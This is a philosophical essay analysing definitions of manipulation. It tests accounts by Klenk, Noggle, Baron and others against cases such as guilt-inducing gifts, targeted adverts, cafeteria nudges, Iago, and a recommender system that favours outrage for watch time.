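Manne (2014) goes further and suggests that "people can even behave manipulatively despite consciously intending not to". Suppose Joan's sister tells her how the gifts make everyone feel. Joan is horrified and resolves to stop. At Christmas she sends each relative a small present and a card that says, "Please don't feel you have to call. I know how busy you all are." They feel worse than ever, and some of them think Joan is doing the same thing again.

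One reply is that Joan has an unconscious intention to make them feel guilty. This is easiest to believe if there is evidence besides the guilt itself. For example, she might give larger gifts after a missed birthday and smaller ones after a visit, or feel disappointed by a cheerful thank-you letter. The philosopher Kate Abramson also allows for unconscious aims in her definition of gaslighting, which Manne quotes in a 2023 paper. On this definition, the gaslighter tries "consciously or not" to convince someone that her perceptions and beliefs are utterly groundless.

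Manne can accept most of this reply. In her 2012 paper, she assumes that manipulative behaviour must be intentional, but adds that people can do something intentionally without being fully deliberate about it or understanding their own motives. She also observes that people accused of manipulation tend to deny it, and that they are often deceiving themselves. So the reply can keep intent as a requirement only if manipulators need not be conscious of what they intend.

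Noggle recommended his account partly because influencers can usually tell what they intend. If unconscious intentions count, this reason is weaker, because Joan may be no better able than her relatives to tell what she intends.

We risk finding an unconscious intention behind every unfortunate effect. Imagine a rich cousin who gives everyone lavish presents because he enjoys shopping. His poorer relatives feel guilty because they can't afford to give him anything comparable. Nothing suggests that he wants them to feel guilty, and he would buy the same presents if they didn't. It would be unfair to call him manipulative.

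The other reply is that Joan resembles this cousin. Her gifts have a manipulative effect, but she isn't manipulating anyone. *Tactics of Manipulation* (1987), by the psychologist David Buss and colleagues, draws a similar distinction. It uses "evocation" for the ways people unintentionally draw predictable reactions from others. Very active children, for example, seem to evoke stricter control from their parents. It reserves "manipulation" for tactics that people use intentionally. Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022) also separates what it takes to be manipulated from what it takes to manipulate. On that view, the relatives could have been manipulated even though Joan is not a manipulator.

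The reply is convincing if the Christmas card was merely clumsy. If Joan would have left out the line about calling if she had seen how it sounded, and would have been content to hear nothing, "tactless" is a better word for her than "manipulative". The reply is less convincing if her gifts keep changing with the amount of attention she gets, because then the relatives' reactions help explain what she does.

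This could be true even if Joan has no unconscious intention. She might send a parcel, get a call that cheers her up, and send another, until sending them becomes a habit. Her influence would then be directed in the sense explained earlier, since it would persist because of its effect.

Manne's stronger claim therefore seems right about people who rarely act on their good resolutions. It is less plausible about someone who does act on them. If Joan gives up the parcels and asks her sister to read every card before she posts it, she isn't being reckless, and Baron would have no reason to call her manipulative even if the relatives still felt guilty.

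### Children and habits

A demanding intent condition is least plausible when applied to people who can't form complicated intentions. A three-year-old who wants a biscuit puts on a pitiful face, checks whether her father is looking, and adds a sob when the face doesn't work. She intends to get a particular response from him. But she presumably has no view about how much pity he ought to feel, so she can't be trying to make him feel too much. Klenk asks whether Noggle's manipulator has to understand the norms that govern the target's beliefs and feelings. If so, the girl is too young to manipulate anyone, though most parents would say she is manipulating her father.

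Baron's condition handles this case better. The girl has an aim and gives little thought to how she achieves it. But the legal idea of recklessness must again be loosened somewhat, because a three-year-old may not know there is anything wrong with the sob. Baron's condition excludes a hungry newborn's crying, which also gets results, because the newborn isn't trying to get anyone to do anything.

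Habit is another problem for the stricter conditions. A man who has got his way for thirty years by sighing at dinner may no longer plan his sighs, just as an experienced driver doesn't plan each change of gear. If manipulation required a deliberate plan, his sighs would have stopped being manipulative once they became habitual.

Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing quoted in the encyclopedia, calls the manipulative behaviour of some patients with personality disorders "an integral part of their interpersonal style". It is often unclear how intentional this behaviour is, but according to the encyclopedia, it would be counterintuitive for a theory to imply that these patients, or children, cannot act manipulatively.

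According to an online encyclopedia article, *Mental manipulation*, the psychologist Marsha Linehan thinks that what looks like manipulation in patients with borderline personality disorder is often an unthinking expression of intense pain, and not deliberate enough to count. This is a good reason for a definition to require some intent, since that protects people in distress from an unfair accusation.

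Baron's fairly weak condition already gives much of that protection. A patient who cries out in pain may not be trying to get anyone to do anything, and so may not meet it. The condition still covers a patient who has learned that talk of suicide keeps visitors from leaving, and who resorts to it without much thought when they start to go. Such a patient may deserve more sympathy than blame, but that doesn't settle whether the behaviour is manipulative.

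The law also separates what people did from how far they are to blame. In 2003, Britain's House of Lords overturned the convictions of two boys, aged 11 and 12, who had set fire to newspapers behind a shop without realising that the fire might spread to the building. The judges decided that the boys had not been reckless, but nobody denied that they had started the fire.

Whether we can treat manipulation the same way depends on whether "manipulate" is more like "burn" or more like "lie". You can burn down a shop without knowing it, but you can't lie without believing that what you say is false. Noggle modelled manipulation on lying. Joan's case seems to fall in between, because she can manipulate her relatives without admitting it to herself, but not if their guilt has nothing to do with why she keeps sending the gifts.

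## The baby adverts: manipulation as careless influence

Zaire works in online marketing and is an expert on adverts that target people based on what they do online. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She has not planned to have children and has never thought much about it. She knows exactly why she is seeing the adverts and does her best to ignore them, but she begins to doubt whether she should stay childless.

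Klenk uses the case as a counterexample to the hidden-influence view, because Zaire understands both the advertisers' method and their interest in her money. He finds it particularly pernicious that the adverts work on her anyway. On his careless-influence view, the adverts are manipulative because the advertisers want something from her and don't care whether their method helps her see any reason for it.

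Klenk is defining manipulative action, so he only has to look at what the advertisers were doing. Turning thirty, rather than the adverts, may have made Zaire think about children, but that would matter if we were asking whether anyone had succeeded in manipulating her.

### The definition

According to Klenk, an influencer aims to manipulate a target if and only if both of these conditions hold:

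- **Aim:** the influencer aims for the target to do, think or feel something through some method.
- **Disregard:** the influencer disregards whether that method reveals to the target any reasons there may be for her to do, think or feel it.

The aim condition requires the influence to be directed. If Zaire's sister leaves a pram in the hall because there is no room elsewhere, and the sight of it makes Zaire want a baby, the sister has not manipulated her. One of Klenk's examples does not clearly meet this condition. Taylor, who hates drinking, moves into a cheap fraternity house and feels that he must drink to keep his place. Klenk calls this manipulation, but he doesn't mention anyone who wants Taylor to drink.

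Zaire's case also depends on what the advertisers intended. Presumably they want to sell prams. If they were looking for women who are already pregnant, her doubts about staying childless are a side effect, and they were at most trying to manipulate her into buying a pram. If they have found that such adverts make women of her age want children, and run them partly for that reason, the charge of manipulation is much more serious.

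The disregard condition makes the influence careless. Klenk imagines a typical manipulator thinking, roughly, "I would have chosen this method even if it did not reveal your reasons." The manipulator need not think this consciously. He need not be lazy either. The advertisers, for example, may have spent a fortune testing their pictures.

A careless influencer may still care a great deal whether the target has reasons. Parents can be certain that a tired three-year-old has good reasons to go to bed, but they may tell her that her teddy bear is lonely upstairs because she is too young to follow those reasons and the story gets her to bed. On Klenk's definition they are manipulating her, though he suspects that this is often permissible. He also thinks his view explains why we expect parents to explain more as a child grows older.

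The definition covers pressure as well as trickery. When Hansel sulked, for example, he wasn't trying to help Gretel see why they should eat Chinese food.

### Revealing reasons without arguing

For Klenk, a method is *reason-revealing* if it makes the target more likely to do what her reasons support, and to do it because she recognises those reasons. Recognising a reason need not involve an argument, and Klenk points out that many of the ways people respond to reasons are emotional. A friend who touches your arm as the sun comes up over the mountains may help you notice something worth being moved by without arguing for anything.

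Sunstein, by contrast, asks whether an influence sufficiently engages people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Klenk replies that we often have good reasons for unreflective thoughts and feelings. An influencer can try to reveal those reasons without getting anyone to deliberate.

The view therefore gives a plausible account of shocking pictures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that graphic images of the dangers of smoking aren't obviously manipulative, even if they tell people nothing new. A smoker may know the statistics and still not take them seriously until he sees a diseased lung. On this view, a health ministry that chooses the picture to help him take them seriously is not manipulating him. But a ministry that uses whatever makes most people quit, and would just as readily have used a picture of a film star, is manipulating him even if it chooses the same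 picture of a lung.

Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, describes a politician who puts a picture of foreign-looking people in an advert because it will stir up racial hatred. Klenk says that she manipulates voters because she did not choose the picture to show them any reason to vote for her. But a politician who sincerely thinks the same picture shows voters a real danger is trying to reveal a reason, so on Klenk's account she does not manipulate them. Noggle's and Gorin's accounts gave the same result for the sincere racist candidate.

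Klenk seems willing to accept this. In the 2023 paper he adopts what he calls a narrow reading of his view, on which only the influencer's motives count, not whether the method reveals any reasons.

### Two tests

Since motives are hard to observe, Klenk's manuscript "Interpersonal Manipulation" offers two counterfactual tests, which he calls Negligence I and Negligence II. More descriptive names for them would be the *motive test* and the *method test*:

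- **Motive test:** if the method had not revealed to the target any reasons for doing what the influencer wants, he would have chosen a different one.
- **Method test:** the method that the influencer chooses would reveal reasons to the target.

Both statements are true of someone who is simply trying to persuade. If they are false, the influencer is manipulating.

Zaire's advertisers fail the motive test because they would have run the adverts as long as these sold prams, even if the adverts showed her no reason to buy a pram, let alone to have a baby. The advertisers seem to fail the method test too. Zaire already knew that babies smile and that prams exist, and seeing this forty times a day does not help her work out whether she has reason to want a child.

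The manager of a school cafeteria knows that pupils eat more of some foods if he puts them in certain places. He wants the pupils to eat healthily, so he puts the salad at eye level. He would have put it there even if this showed them no reason to eat salad, so he fails the motive test. He also fails the method test, because the salad's position reveals very little to the pupils beyond the fact that there is salad. By these tests he manipulates the pupils, even though he means well.

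Suppose a teacher wants her class to believe a theorem. She looks at several proofs and picks the one her pupils will find clearest. She would have used another if it had not helped them see why the theorem is true, so she passes the motive test. The proof does help them see this, so she also passes the method test. Like the advertisers, she aimed at a particular belief and chose her means for their effect, but she wanted her pupils to understand.

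Someone can fail one test and pass the other, and Klenk is inconsistent about whether that counts as manipulation. By his formula, failing either test is enough, but in the sentence before it he says that manipulation involves failing both. Suppose another teacher picks the same clear proof because pupils give her better ratings when they feel they have understood something. She would have used a soothing but empty diagram if they had liked that more. She fails the motive test and passes the method test, so she is a manipulator only by the formula. Klenk needs the formula because he says that a politician who gives voters good arguments only to win their votes is manipulating them, and the politician also passes the method test.

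Under the formula, an honest teacher who misjudges her class and picks a proof that is too hard for them also counts as manipulative, though nobody would call her that. She fails the method test because the proof reveals no reasons to her students. She fails even the motive test if it is taken literally, because she chose a proof that revealed no reasons. The obvious repair is to drop the method test and ask what she would have done if she had *believed* that the proof would not help.

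Klenk added the method test because of a puzzle about Mr Spock, the strictly logical character in *Star Trek*. Suppose you can influence Spock only by sending him written proofs, which always reveal reasons to him. The motive test then gives no sensible result, because no method would have failed to reveal reasons. It seems to follow that you can't manipulate Spock, and Klenk thinks this is wrong, since people can use good reasoning for bad ends. But the method test doesn't help, because every proof you send passes it. A better test would be whether you would have sent Spock something other than a proof if that had been possible and worked better.

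Even Klenk seems to have got a test of this kind the wrong way round. His 2021 paper discusses Headspace, a meditation app that reminds users to be mindful. He asks whether the designers would have chosen the reminders if they had revealed no reasons to be mindful, and says that the reminders are manipulative if the answer is "no". On his own account, the answer that indicates manipulation should be "yes", because designers who only want people to keep opening the app would have sent the reminders anyway.

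### Salad and other nudges

The cafeteria is a standard example of a *nudge*. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler introduced the term for subtle, non-coercive influences that someone deliberately builds into a decision so that people will choose better. Philosophers disagree about which nudges are manipulative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many think the answer depends on the psychological mechanism, but they have not agreed on which mechanisms matter. On Klenk's view, we can set the mechanism aside and ask why the manager put the salad there.

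Klenk also uses the case against Noggle. The manager wants the pupils to eat salad, and if they do so for a poor reason or for no reason, that is a side effect. Klenk adds that a manager who wanted pupils to choose their food badly would seem no more manipulative than this one. That is debatable, since a manager who enjoyed making children choose thoughtlessly would be sinister. But Klenk is right that the ordinary manager has no such aim.

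Some defenders of nudges argue that the manager can't be manipulating anyone, because he has to put something at eye level. The encyclopedia answers with the example of Jones, who is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He takes advantage of this to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse Jones for bumping his rival out on purpose.

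Klenk's definition fits this answer well. A manager who fills the shelves in the order the food arrives may also put salad at eye level, and the pupils will eat just as much of it. But he doesn't meet the aim condition, because he wasn't trying to influence anyone. A manager can also nudge without manipulating, for example by labelling each pudding with its sugar content because he wants the pupils to know it. The encyclopedia warns that even accurate labels may be manipulative, because someone selects the information, and nutritional labels may lead people to think about health instead of taste. On Klenk's view, whether the labels are manipulative depends on whether the manager chose the information to inform the pupils or only to change what they ate.

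The verdict on the salad is less certain than the verdict on Jones. If the manager had spent a year explaining nutrition to eight-year-olds who took no notice, and then moved the salad, he would still prefer them to understand. Calling him "careless" seems unkind, and calling him "indifferent" seems false. Yet he chose the shelf because it works, which is the same reason a manager who never thought of explaining anything would have.

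### Bullshit, lies and Iago

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made "bullshit" a technical term for what people say when they do not care whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, intends to communicate something false. Noggle modelled manipulation on lying, but *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* says that it is more like bullshit. This comparison helps with cases in which the manipulator gives good reasons, because a manipulator will offer a sound argument if it works, just as a bullshitter will say something true if it suits him.

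In later writing, Klenk gives the example of people who pass on fake news. They often choose a story to show which group they belong to, not because it gives readers a reason to believe anything, and they may not care whether anyone believes it.

Don Fallis suggests that people can deceive or bullshit only where others expect them to speak truthfully. Klenk doubts that manipulation has a similar limit. He thinks lovers, parents and bantering friends can manipulate one another where nobody expects reasons, and that the situation affects only whether the manipulation is wrong. Breakey would presumably disagree, having thought there could be no rational manipulation where people should expect one-sidedness.

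The comparison with bullshit fits Iago badly. To keep Othello jealous, he has to know what would clear Desdemona and make sure Othello doesn't find out. He pays close attention to Othello's reasons because they threaten his plan. If disregarding something means not caring about it either way, Iago is not careless. He is much more like a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to keep others from it.

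Klenk replies that Iago was scheming and highly deliberate but "utterly negligent regarding Othello's reasons". Iago cared whether Othello saw those reasons only because it affected what Othello would do. Klenk says something similar about fraudsters. A man who invents a distressing message to get money out of you has no interest in deceiving you for its own sake, and would presumably have been content to tell the truth if it had made him as much money.

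This is a reasonable description of most manipulators. But Klenk admits that there may be a few "Augustinian fraudsters", who deceive for the sake of deceiving. Such a person wants you not to see your reasons, and would give up a method that revealed them even if it got him your money. He seems to be a clear case of a manipulator, but he is not careless about whether you see your reasons.

The disregard condition is also hard to apply to Iago, because it mentions only reasons *for* what the influencer wants, and Iago mostly hides reasons against it. Klenk can say that a one-sided method doesn't really reveal reasons, because it makes people less likely to do what their reasons support on the whole. That reply covers Iago, but not Breakey's Anna, who leaves out facts about fetal development because she thinks they would mislead Bob. Klenk's view probably doesn't count her as manipulating Bob,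 since she is trying to make him respond to the reasons as she sees them.

### From careless to indifferent

Klenk's name for his view has changed from "careless" in 2021 to "negligent" in the manuscript and the 2022 chapter, and now to "indifference". Carelessness and negligence both suggest an oversight, but Zaire's advertisers have not overlooked anything. "Indifference" better suits people who plan carefully but don't choose their methods based on whether those methods reveal reasons.

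The definition also changed. In 2021 it required that the manipulator *disregard* something, a condition the manuscript replaces with the two tests. Under the 2023 definition, an influencer who wants to be effective is manipulating people unless the aim of revealing reasons explains his choice of method. Klenk also now understands aims in terms of function, which lets him include software.

The new formula solves several of the problems above. Neither Iago nor a fraudster who loves deceiving people acts in order to reveal reasons, so it no longer matters whether they are indifferent or hostile to reasons. The teacher who chose too hard a proof does not count as manipulating her pupils, because she chose it to show them why the theorem is true, but the teacher who wanted good ratings does. Even sending Spock a proof can count as manipulation, if the wish to show him his reasons plays no part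 in why the person sends it.

Klenk explains the formula with an organisation that decides, for good moral reasons, to tell people how its algorithm works, and then has to choose how to tell them. If it makes videos because people learn well from them, it is not manipulating anyone. If it makes videos to win favour, it is manipulating them despite its good reasons for being open, because manipulation depends on why it chose the method, not why it wanted the result.

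But the formula now specifies only what does *not* explain the choice of method, and that may include too much. As an example of a motive other than revealing reasons, Klenk mentions developers who publish information in a certain way just because their software library has that feature. If they hope that users will read the information, they have an aim, and they chose their method for convenience. It would be very harsh to call that manipulation.

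Klenk has tentatively suggested a more lenient reading, on which the aim to reveal reasons need not be the influencer's main motive, as long as it is among the causes of the choice and would have led to the same choice in a range of other circumstances. The developers would meet this condition if they would have dropped the feature had they found that it confused everyone. The cafeteria manager who tried explanation first would probably still not meet it, because he gave up on explanation when it didn't work. On this reading, manipulators are people who give up the aim of revealing reasons too easily, but Klenk doesn't specify where that threshold lies.

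In the encyclopedia entry he revised in March 2026, Noggle groups Klenk's view with Baron's as one that defines manipulation by the manipulator's state of mind. He also sees a similarity to trickery, because Klenk's manipulator is negligent about whether he is tricking the target into changing for a bad reason or for no reason. This is true of the 2021 version of Klenk's view. The similarity is weaker in the later version, where someone who chooses a method for its effect and reveals excellent reasons by accident can still count as a manipulator, although he has tricked nobody.

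### Does it cover too much?

Suppose your friend's father has died and you put on a film that always makes her laugh. You choose it to make her feel better, not to show her a reason to feel better, and it doesn't show her one. By Klenk's definition, you are manipulating her. Holding her hand may be different, because it can help her recognise that she isn't alone. Most people comforting a friend don't think about which of these they are doing.

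Klenk accepts that many influences will count as manipulative under his definition, such as those in commerce, where sellers seldom aim to reveal the buyer's reasons. He argues that we should resist thinking of "manipulation" as a negative word. His definition is meant to identify manipulation, and a separate theory of appropriate influence should tell us when it is wrong. So you can manipulate your friend by putting on the film and be a good friend for doing so.

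The encyclopedia's general objection to this kind of reply is that even if we use "manipulation" neutrally, we still want to know what distinguishes the wrongful cases from the others. Klenk begins to answer this by proposing that manipulation is wrong if it violates norms that call for persuasion in the situation. A grieving friend doesn't need to be persuaded of anything, whereas a patient deciding on an operation does. This is sensible, but much of what people hoped to settle with a definition then depends on those norms.

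Klenk is also less neutral in his 2024 paper, *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, which introduces manipulation as "a morally dubious form of influence" and recommends that engineers design systems to avoid it. He rejects the idea that manipulation is whatever lies between persuasion and coercion, because dressing up for a job interview also lies between them but does not look like manipulation. He also criticises a broad definition by Kenton and colleagues (2021) for covering too many things.

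His own definition seems to have the same problem with the interview. A candidate who wears a suit to make a good impression has chosen a method for its effect. She could say that the suit reveals a reason to hire her, since it shows that she takes the job seriously. But the encyclopedia points out that dressing up once is little evidence of what someone is like from day to day, and many candidates would wear a clown costume if interviewers preferred it. If Klenk is using "manipulation" neutrally, he can say that she is manipulating the panel harmlessly, but then he can't use the same case against his opponents.

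One political worry is who decides what people's reasons are. Ulrik Franke has connected the debate about manipulative transparency with fears about positive liberty, the freedom to be one's own master. The traditional fear is that rulers will claim to know what people would want if they were wiser, and impose it on them in the name of freedom. Klenk (2024) replies to Franke and defends the indifference view in *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency*. The worry seems more pressing for a regulator who applies the view than for the definition itself. An influencer can try to show people their reasons without an official list of them, but a regulator needs some idea of what those reasons are to judge whether a firm has tried to show them.

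### Threats and posters

Coercion is a harder case. Klenk thinks that coercers, unlike manipulators, depend on reasons. If Cody's threat had not shown Valerie an excellent reason to hand over her money, he would have tried something else. He therefore passes the motive test. He also passes the method test, so he falls into the same category as the teacher who gives a proof.

The tests imply that coercion isn't manipulation, which one might welcome, but they also rule out cases that Klenk wants to count as manipulation. In one of his examples, Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife, Carola, that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. Klenk calls this a paradigm of manipulation. Yet Mark is relying on Carola to see a good reason for eating, just as Cody relied on Valerie, and he would have said something else if he had expected her to miss it.

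Klenk could reply that neither man reveals an existing reason, because each creates a reason and then points to it. If only existing reasons count, both men fail to reveal reasons, and coercion becomes a kind of manipulation. Klenk accepts this in his 2021 paper, saying that coercion may be manipulation with something added, such as force and a loss of agency. This is at least consistent, though it is a surprising end to a paper that criticises others for failing to distinguish the two. The reply may also count too many things as manipulation, because an employer who offers you a higher wage creates a reason too.

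Klenk could also say that Cody and Mark care about reasons only as a means, while a persuader is satisfied only if the other person acts on an understanding of her reasons. This seems closer to what he has in mind, and it has the same consequence for coercion. It also makes persuasion rather rare. Rick, who gave Valerie good reasons to donate to his charity, might have been satisfied if she had donated without listening to them.

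Klenk's main complaint about a rival view, which he associates with Gorin, is that it demands too much of persuaders. On that view, you manipulate people if you do not care whether what you want them to do is reasonable for them. Klenk gives the example of a marketer who puts up a poster setting out the real benefits of a new medicine. She need not care about the aims of everyone who walks past, yet she doesn't seem to be manipulating them. Klenk concludes that manipulation depends on whether the influencer cares about the method, not the outcome.

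The poster is a good example, but it shows less than Klenk suggests. Gorin's account also covers influencers who care about the outcome and use a method that has no bearing on it, such as the doctor who chose between "90% survive" and "10% die", so the two views differ only about people like the marketer. We also don't yet know why she listed the benefits. If she wanted people to judge the medicine for themselves, Klenk is right. If she listed them because lists of benefits sold more medicine than pictures of happy families, she is in the same position as Zaire's advertisers, and her poster is manipulative by Klenk's own definition, even though it is accurate and useful.

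## The recommender system: influence without human intent

Zaire's advertisers were people who wanted to sell prams. But on a video site, a program often chooses what each viewer sees next, and no one at the company needs to have an opinion about any particular choice.

Suppose a site can fill its front page with either an informative feed that explains the week's news or an outrage feed that shows people behaving disgracefully. For a week, a program gives each feed to half of the viewers and records how long they watch. Viewers watch the informative feed for an average of 10 minutes a day and the outrage feed for 14, so the program gives everyone the outrage feed. It would have given everyone the informative feed if the figures had been reversed.

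Real recommender systems are much more complicated, but similar in some ways. According to a chapter by Jessica Pepp and colleagues in Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), YouTube's system ranks videos by the viewer's interests and by measures such as clicks and watch time. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Micah Carroll, Alan Chan and colleagues note that companies have had to deliberately push angry posts and clickbait down their rankings. The researchers take this as some evidence that recommenders can learn to favour such material without anyone programming them to.

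### What the trial shows

On Klenk's careless-influence view, the test for manipulation is whether an influencer chose a method without regard to whether it reveals reasons. The program looks like an extreme case, because it compares two averages, neither of which measures whether the videos tell viewers anything worth knowing. Klenk makes the same point about YouTube, whose system doesn't "stop to ask" whether an extremist video gives the user any reason to watch it.

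The reversed figures show that the program does not favor outrage for its own sake, but not that it gives no weight to information. Suppose the engineers had added three minutes to the informative feed's score because they wanted people to learn something. That feed would have lost 13 to 14 with the original figures and won 17 to 10 with the reversed ones. A program that gives information this much weight would therefore have made the same two choices as one that gives it none.

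A better test would keep the viewing times equal and change what the feeds contain. If both feeds held people for 12 minutes, the program with the bonus would always pick the informative one, and the other program would score the two equally. The invented example stipulates that only minutes count, but outsiders seldom know what counts on a real site. Carroll and colleagues point out that even Twitter, which had published parts of its recommendation algorithm by 2023, had not published the numerical weights that an auditor would most need.

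Even if the recommender system is optimized only for minutes watched, the outrage feed may show viewers reasons to feel and act as they do. Someone who learns that officials have stolen from a hospital has a reason to be angry, and perhaps a reason to keep watching.

It is also unclear whether ignoring something amounts to being careless about it. Kitchen scales ignore whether the flour is stale, but nobody would call them careless, because they can't pay attention to staleness. Klenk once argued that technology is manipulative because it can't care about our reasons, but in a note to *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* he says he is no longer sure. Perhaps being unable to care makes a machine manipulative, or perhaps it means that the concept of manipulation doesn't apply to machines at all.

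### If no mental state is necessary

A definition can avoid the problem by leaving out the influencer's state of mind. Barnhill's published definition does this, at least on a literal reading, because it mentions only the effect on the target. Pepp and colleagues observe that by this definition Facebook's advertising algorithm manipulates people when, for example, it makes them want shoes they can't afford.

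They also see that the definition then covers too much. Jane is superstitious about stepping on cracks in the pavement. She mistakes a thin streak of mud for a crack, becomes anxious, and changes her stride to avoid it. The mud causes a false belief, an unwarranted fear and a pointless desire, but it doesn't manipulate her.

Pepp and colleagues therefore propose a further necessary condition. A feature or piece of behaviour manipulates someone only if its tendency to influence people like her in that way is part of why it occurs. The outrage feed meets this condition because it is on the front page for its effect on viewers, but the mud does not, since it would have looked the same if nobody had ever worried about cracks. The condition is close to directed influence, described above. Joan's gifts also meet it if the guilt they produce helps to explain why she sends them.

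The condition gives sensible results when a feed has several effects. Suppose the outrage feed keeps people watching by making them angry, and also gives them bad dreams. The anger helps to explain why the program kept the feed, although the program never measured anger. The dreams don't, since the program would have kept the feed even if viewers had slept well. So the feed may manipulate people into being angry, but not into sleeping badly.

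The condition is only necessary, so we still need to know which influences are of the manipulative kind. On Barnhill's answer, the viewers' anger must fall short of the ideals for anger, and someone has to say what those ideals are. Noggle would use the influencer's opinion, but the program has no opinion about how angry people should be. We would have to use the viewers' own standards or an objective one, which raises the same difficulties as Othello's jealousy did. A feed of real scandals that made people as angry as they ought to be would not be manipulative on this account, even if the program had picked it only for the extra four minutes.

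### If only people can manipulate

The opposite answer is that manipulation requires a mind, so the program isn't manipulating anyone. Jongepier and Klenk report an argument for this from Marcia Baron, who imagines someone apologising for having manipulated a friend without meaning to or realising it. Baron thinks the apology sounds odd because manipulation isn't something people do unintentionally. Jongepier and Klenk add that manipulation always seems to be a reason for praise or blame, and that we usually praise and blame only those who can form intentions.

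On this view the program is a tool, like a loudspeaker, and only the people who use it can manipulate anyone. Klenk objects in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* that definitions based on an intention to trick people wrongly exclude manipulation that emerges from a system's automated behaviour. But this objection assumes that such behaviour is manipulation, which defenders of those definitions deny. They can agree that the outrage feed wastes people's time and makes them miserable without calling it manipulation.

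The view that only people can manipulate is harder to accept if we add a mistake to the example. Suppose an engineer at another company meant to rank the feeds by viewers' ratings but typed the wrong column name, so the program ranks them by minutes watched. Nobody there cares about viewing time, yet viewers get the same outrage feed because it is harder to stop watching. On this view, the second company certainly isn't manipulating its viewers, though the first may be.

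Defenders of the view can accept this. A driver who runs someone over by accident isn't a murderer, even though the victim died. This seems right as a description of what the engineer did, but less satisfactory as a description of what is happening to the viewers. In either case, they could reasonably complain that something on the page is there to keep them from leaving.

### Speaking loosely, or changing the concept

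Even someone who thinks only people manipulate may find it useful to talk as if machines did. Pepp and colleagues compare this with saying that a crime scene "suggests" a burglary. The scene has no mind, but it can support a conclusion much as a witness can. Talking this way about machines might help us predict what they will do and decide who should answer for the harm they cause.

Talking about the outrage feed as if it had intentions is helpful up to a point. If you think of the site as trying to keep you there, you will correctly expect it to change the feed when you lose interest. But you may also suspect it of wanting to turn you against the people in the videos, which would be a mistake, because it would have shown you the news if that had kept you there longer. Pepp and colleagues warn that such talk can mislead. For instance, they think it might confuse us about a tobacco company,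 whose workings may not resemble human thought.

This is one of three approaches they consider. They think it more promising to *ameliorate* the concept, a method they take from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. This means asking what legitimate purposes the concept of manipulation serves and which version would serve them best, rather than what the word means now. One purpose is to identify things that repeatedly influence people badly, so that we can stop them. A ranking program repeats its influence on everyone who visits the site, whereas a streak of mud that might upset Jane is a one-off, so there is little point in hunting for such streaks. They also argue that a concept that doesn't require intent would suit lawmakers, who would not have to make unreliable judgments about what someone intended.

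The argument about repetition is good, but the argument about lawmakers is weaker, because courts judge intentions whenever they try someone for fraud or murder, and few of us would want them to stop. Different purposes may also call for different concepts. A regulator deciding whether to restrict a program can ignore intentions, but Tonya can't if she is deciding whether to forgive Irving. Pepp and colleagues could accept this, since they doubt that people share a single concept of manipulation.

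### Manipulation-like influence

Sven Nyholm, in another chapter of the same book, looks for a position between these extremes. He starts from Baron's account of the vice, which covers deceiving people, pressing them, and playing on their emotions, needs or weaknesses. He allows that a self-driving car is a limited sort of agent, because it gets from one place to another without a driver. But he thinks no current technology can have a vice, because none is a moral agent that can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility. He argues that technologies can still relate to people in a *manipulation-like* way, just as a robot that smiles and frowns might have something resembling an emotion without feeling anything.

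The outrage feed resembles manipulation in that it plays on people's emotions, but the mud on the pavement also played on Jane's fears. To separate the two cases, Nyholm would have to say which resemblances matter. An obvious candidate is that the feed is there because of its effect, but Pepp and colleagues would then ask why we shouldn't call the feed manipulation.

Nyholm also endorses a second description, on which people and machines manipulate as a team. Engineers design the program, monitor its performance, update it and decide whether to keep it running, while the program does most of the manipulating. He suggests that we could see Facebook's platform or Amazon's recommender as parts of those companies in this way. This description is probably the most natural one for the first video site, where the staff want people to watch for longer and the program finds ways to make them do so.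 It doesn't fit the company with the mistyped column, because Nyholm's teams pursue goals that certain people have, and nobody at that company has the goal the program serves.

### What the system is for

Klenk replaces the influencer's aim with a function. On this reading, an influence is directed if its function is to affect people, and it is manipulative if the means of influence don't have the function of revealing reasons. For example, the function of a "watch next" button is to get the user to watch another video, and the function of a subscription that is tedious to cancel is to keep subscribers.

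Klenk thinks functions are easier to establish than intentions. Facebook's former president Sean Parker has said that the company's guiding question was how to consume as much of people's time and attention as possible. Even with such a clear statement of intent, Klenk finds only a tenuous connection between what Parker intended and what happens to a particular user, whereas we can say with some confidence what the design does and why it is there.

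The functional reading also lets us call a program careless without supposing that it could have cared. We mean only that its way of selecting feeds serves some end other than informing people. Nor does this view condemn every program that influences people. If a site kept whichever feed left viewers best able to answer questions about the subject they had come to learn about, its function would be to inform them, and it would not be manipulating them even if it changed their beliefs a great deal.

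The mistyped column raises the question of what determines a program's function. If the designers' plans determine it, the program's function is to find the feed that viewers rate most highly, and it is malfunctioning. If a feature's function is whatever effect keeps the feature in place, the program's function is to hold viewers. Klenk says a design can have a function even if no individual, group or machine intended the outcome, so he presumably means something like the second account. That would let him say that both sites treat their viewers in the same way, which seems to be an advantage.

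It also creates a difficulty. Suppose a site about household repairs uses the same program, and people watch the clearest videos longest because those videos show them how to mend a tap. The program keeps these videos because of how long people watch them, but the watch time depends on what viewers learn. It is therefore unclear whether revealing reasons is part of the program's function.

If Klenk counts the whole chain of causes, he gets the attractive result that the repair site isn't manipulative and the outrage feed probably is. But then the politician who uses good arguments only because they win votes isn't manipulative either, since her arguments also work by showing voters their reasons, and Klenk insists that she is. If he counts only the final measure, the politician is still manipulative, but so are the repair site and a music service that plays whichever song people are least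 likely to skip. Klenk acknowledges that avoiding an overly broad category remains a key challenge for his view, and this example suggests that the challenge is more than a matter of detail.

### The careless designer

It may be simpler to look for carelessness in the people who deploy the program. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* describes software that tests two versions of a web page and automatically installs the more successful one. A shop owner who uses it may only want more sales. The winning page might make the cheaper option hard to find, even though the owner didn't intend to trick anyone and may never have looked at the page. Klenk thinks the owner may still be acting manipulatively, because the owner is indifferent to how the page increases sales.

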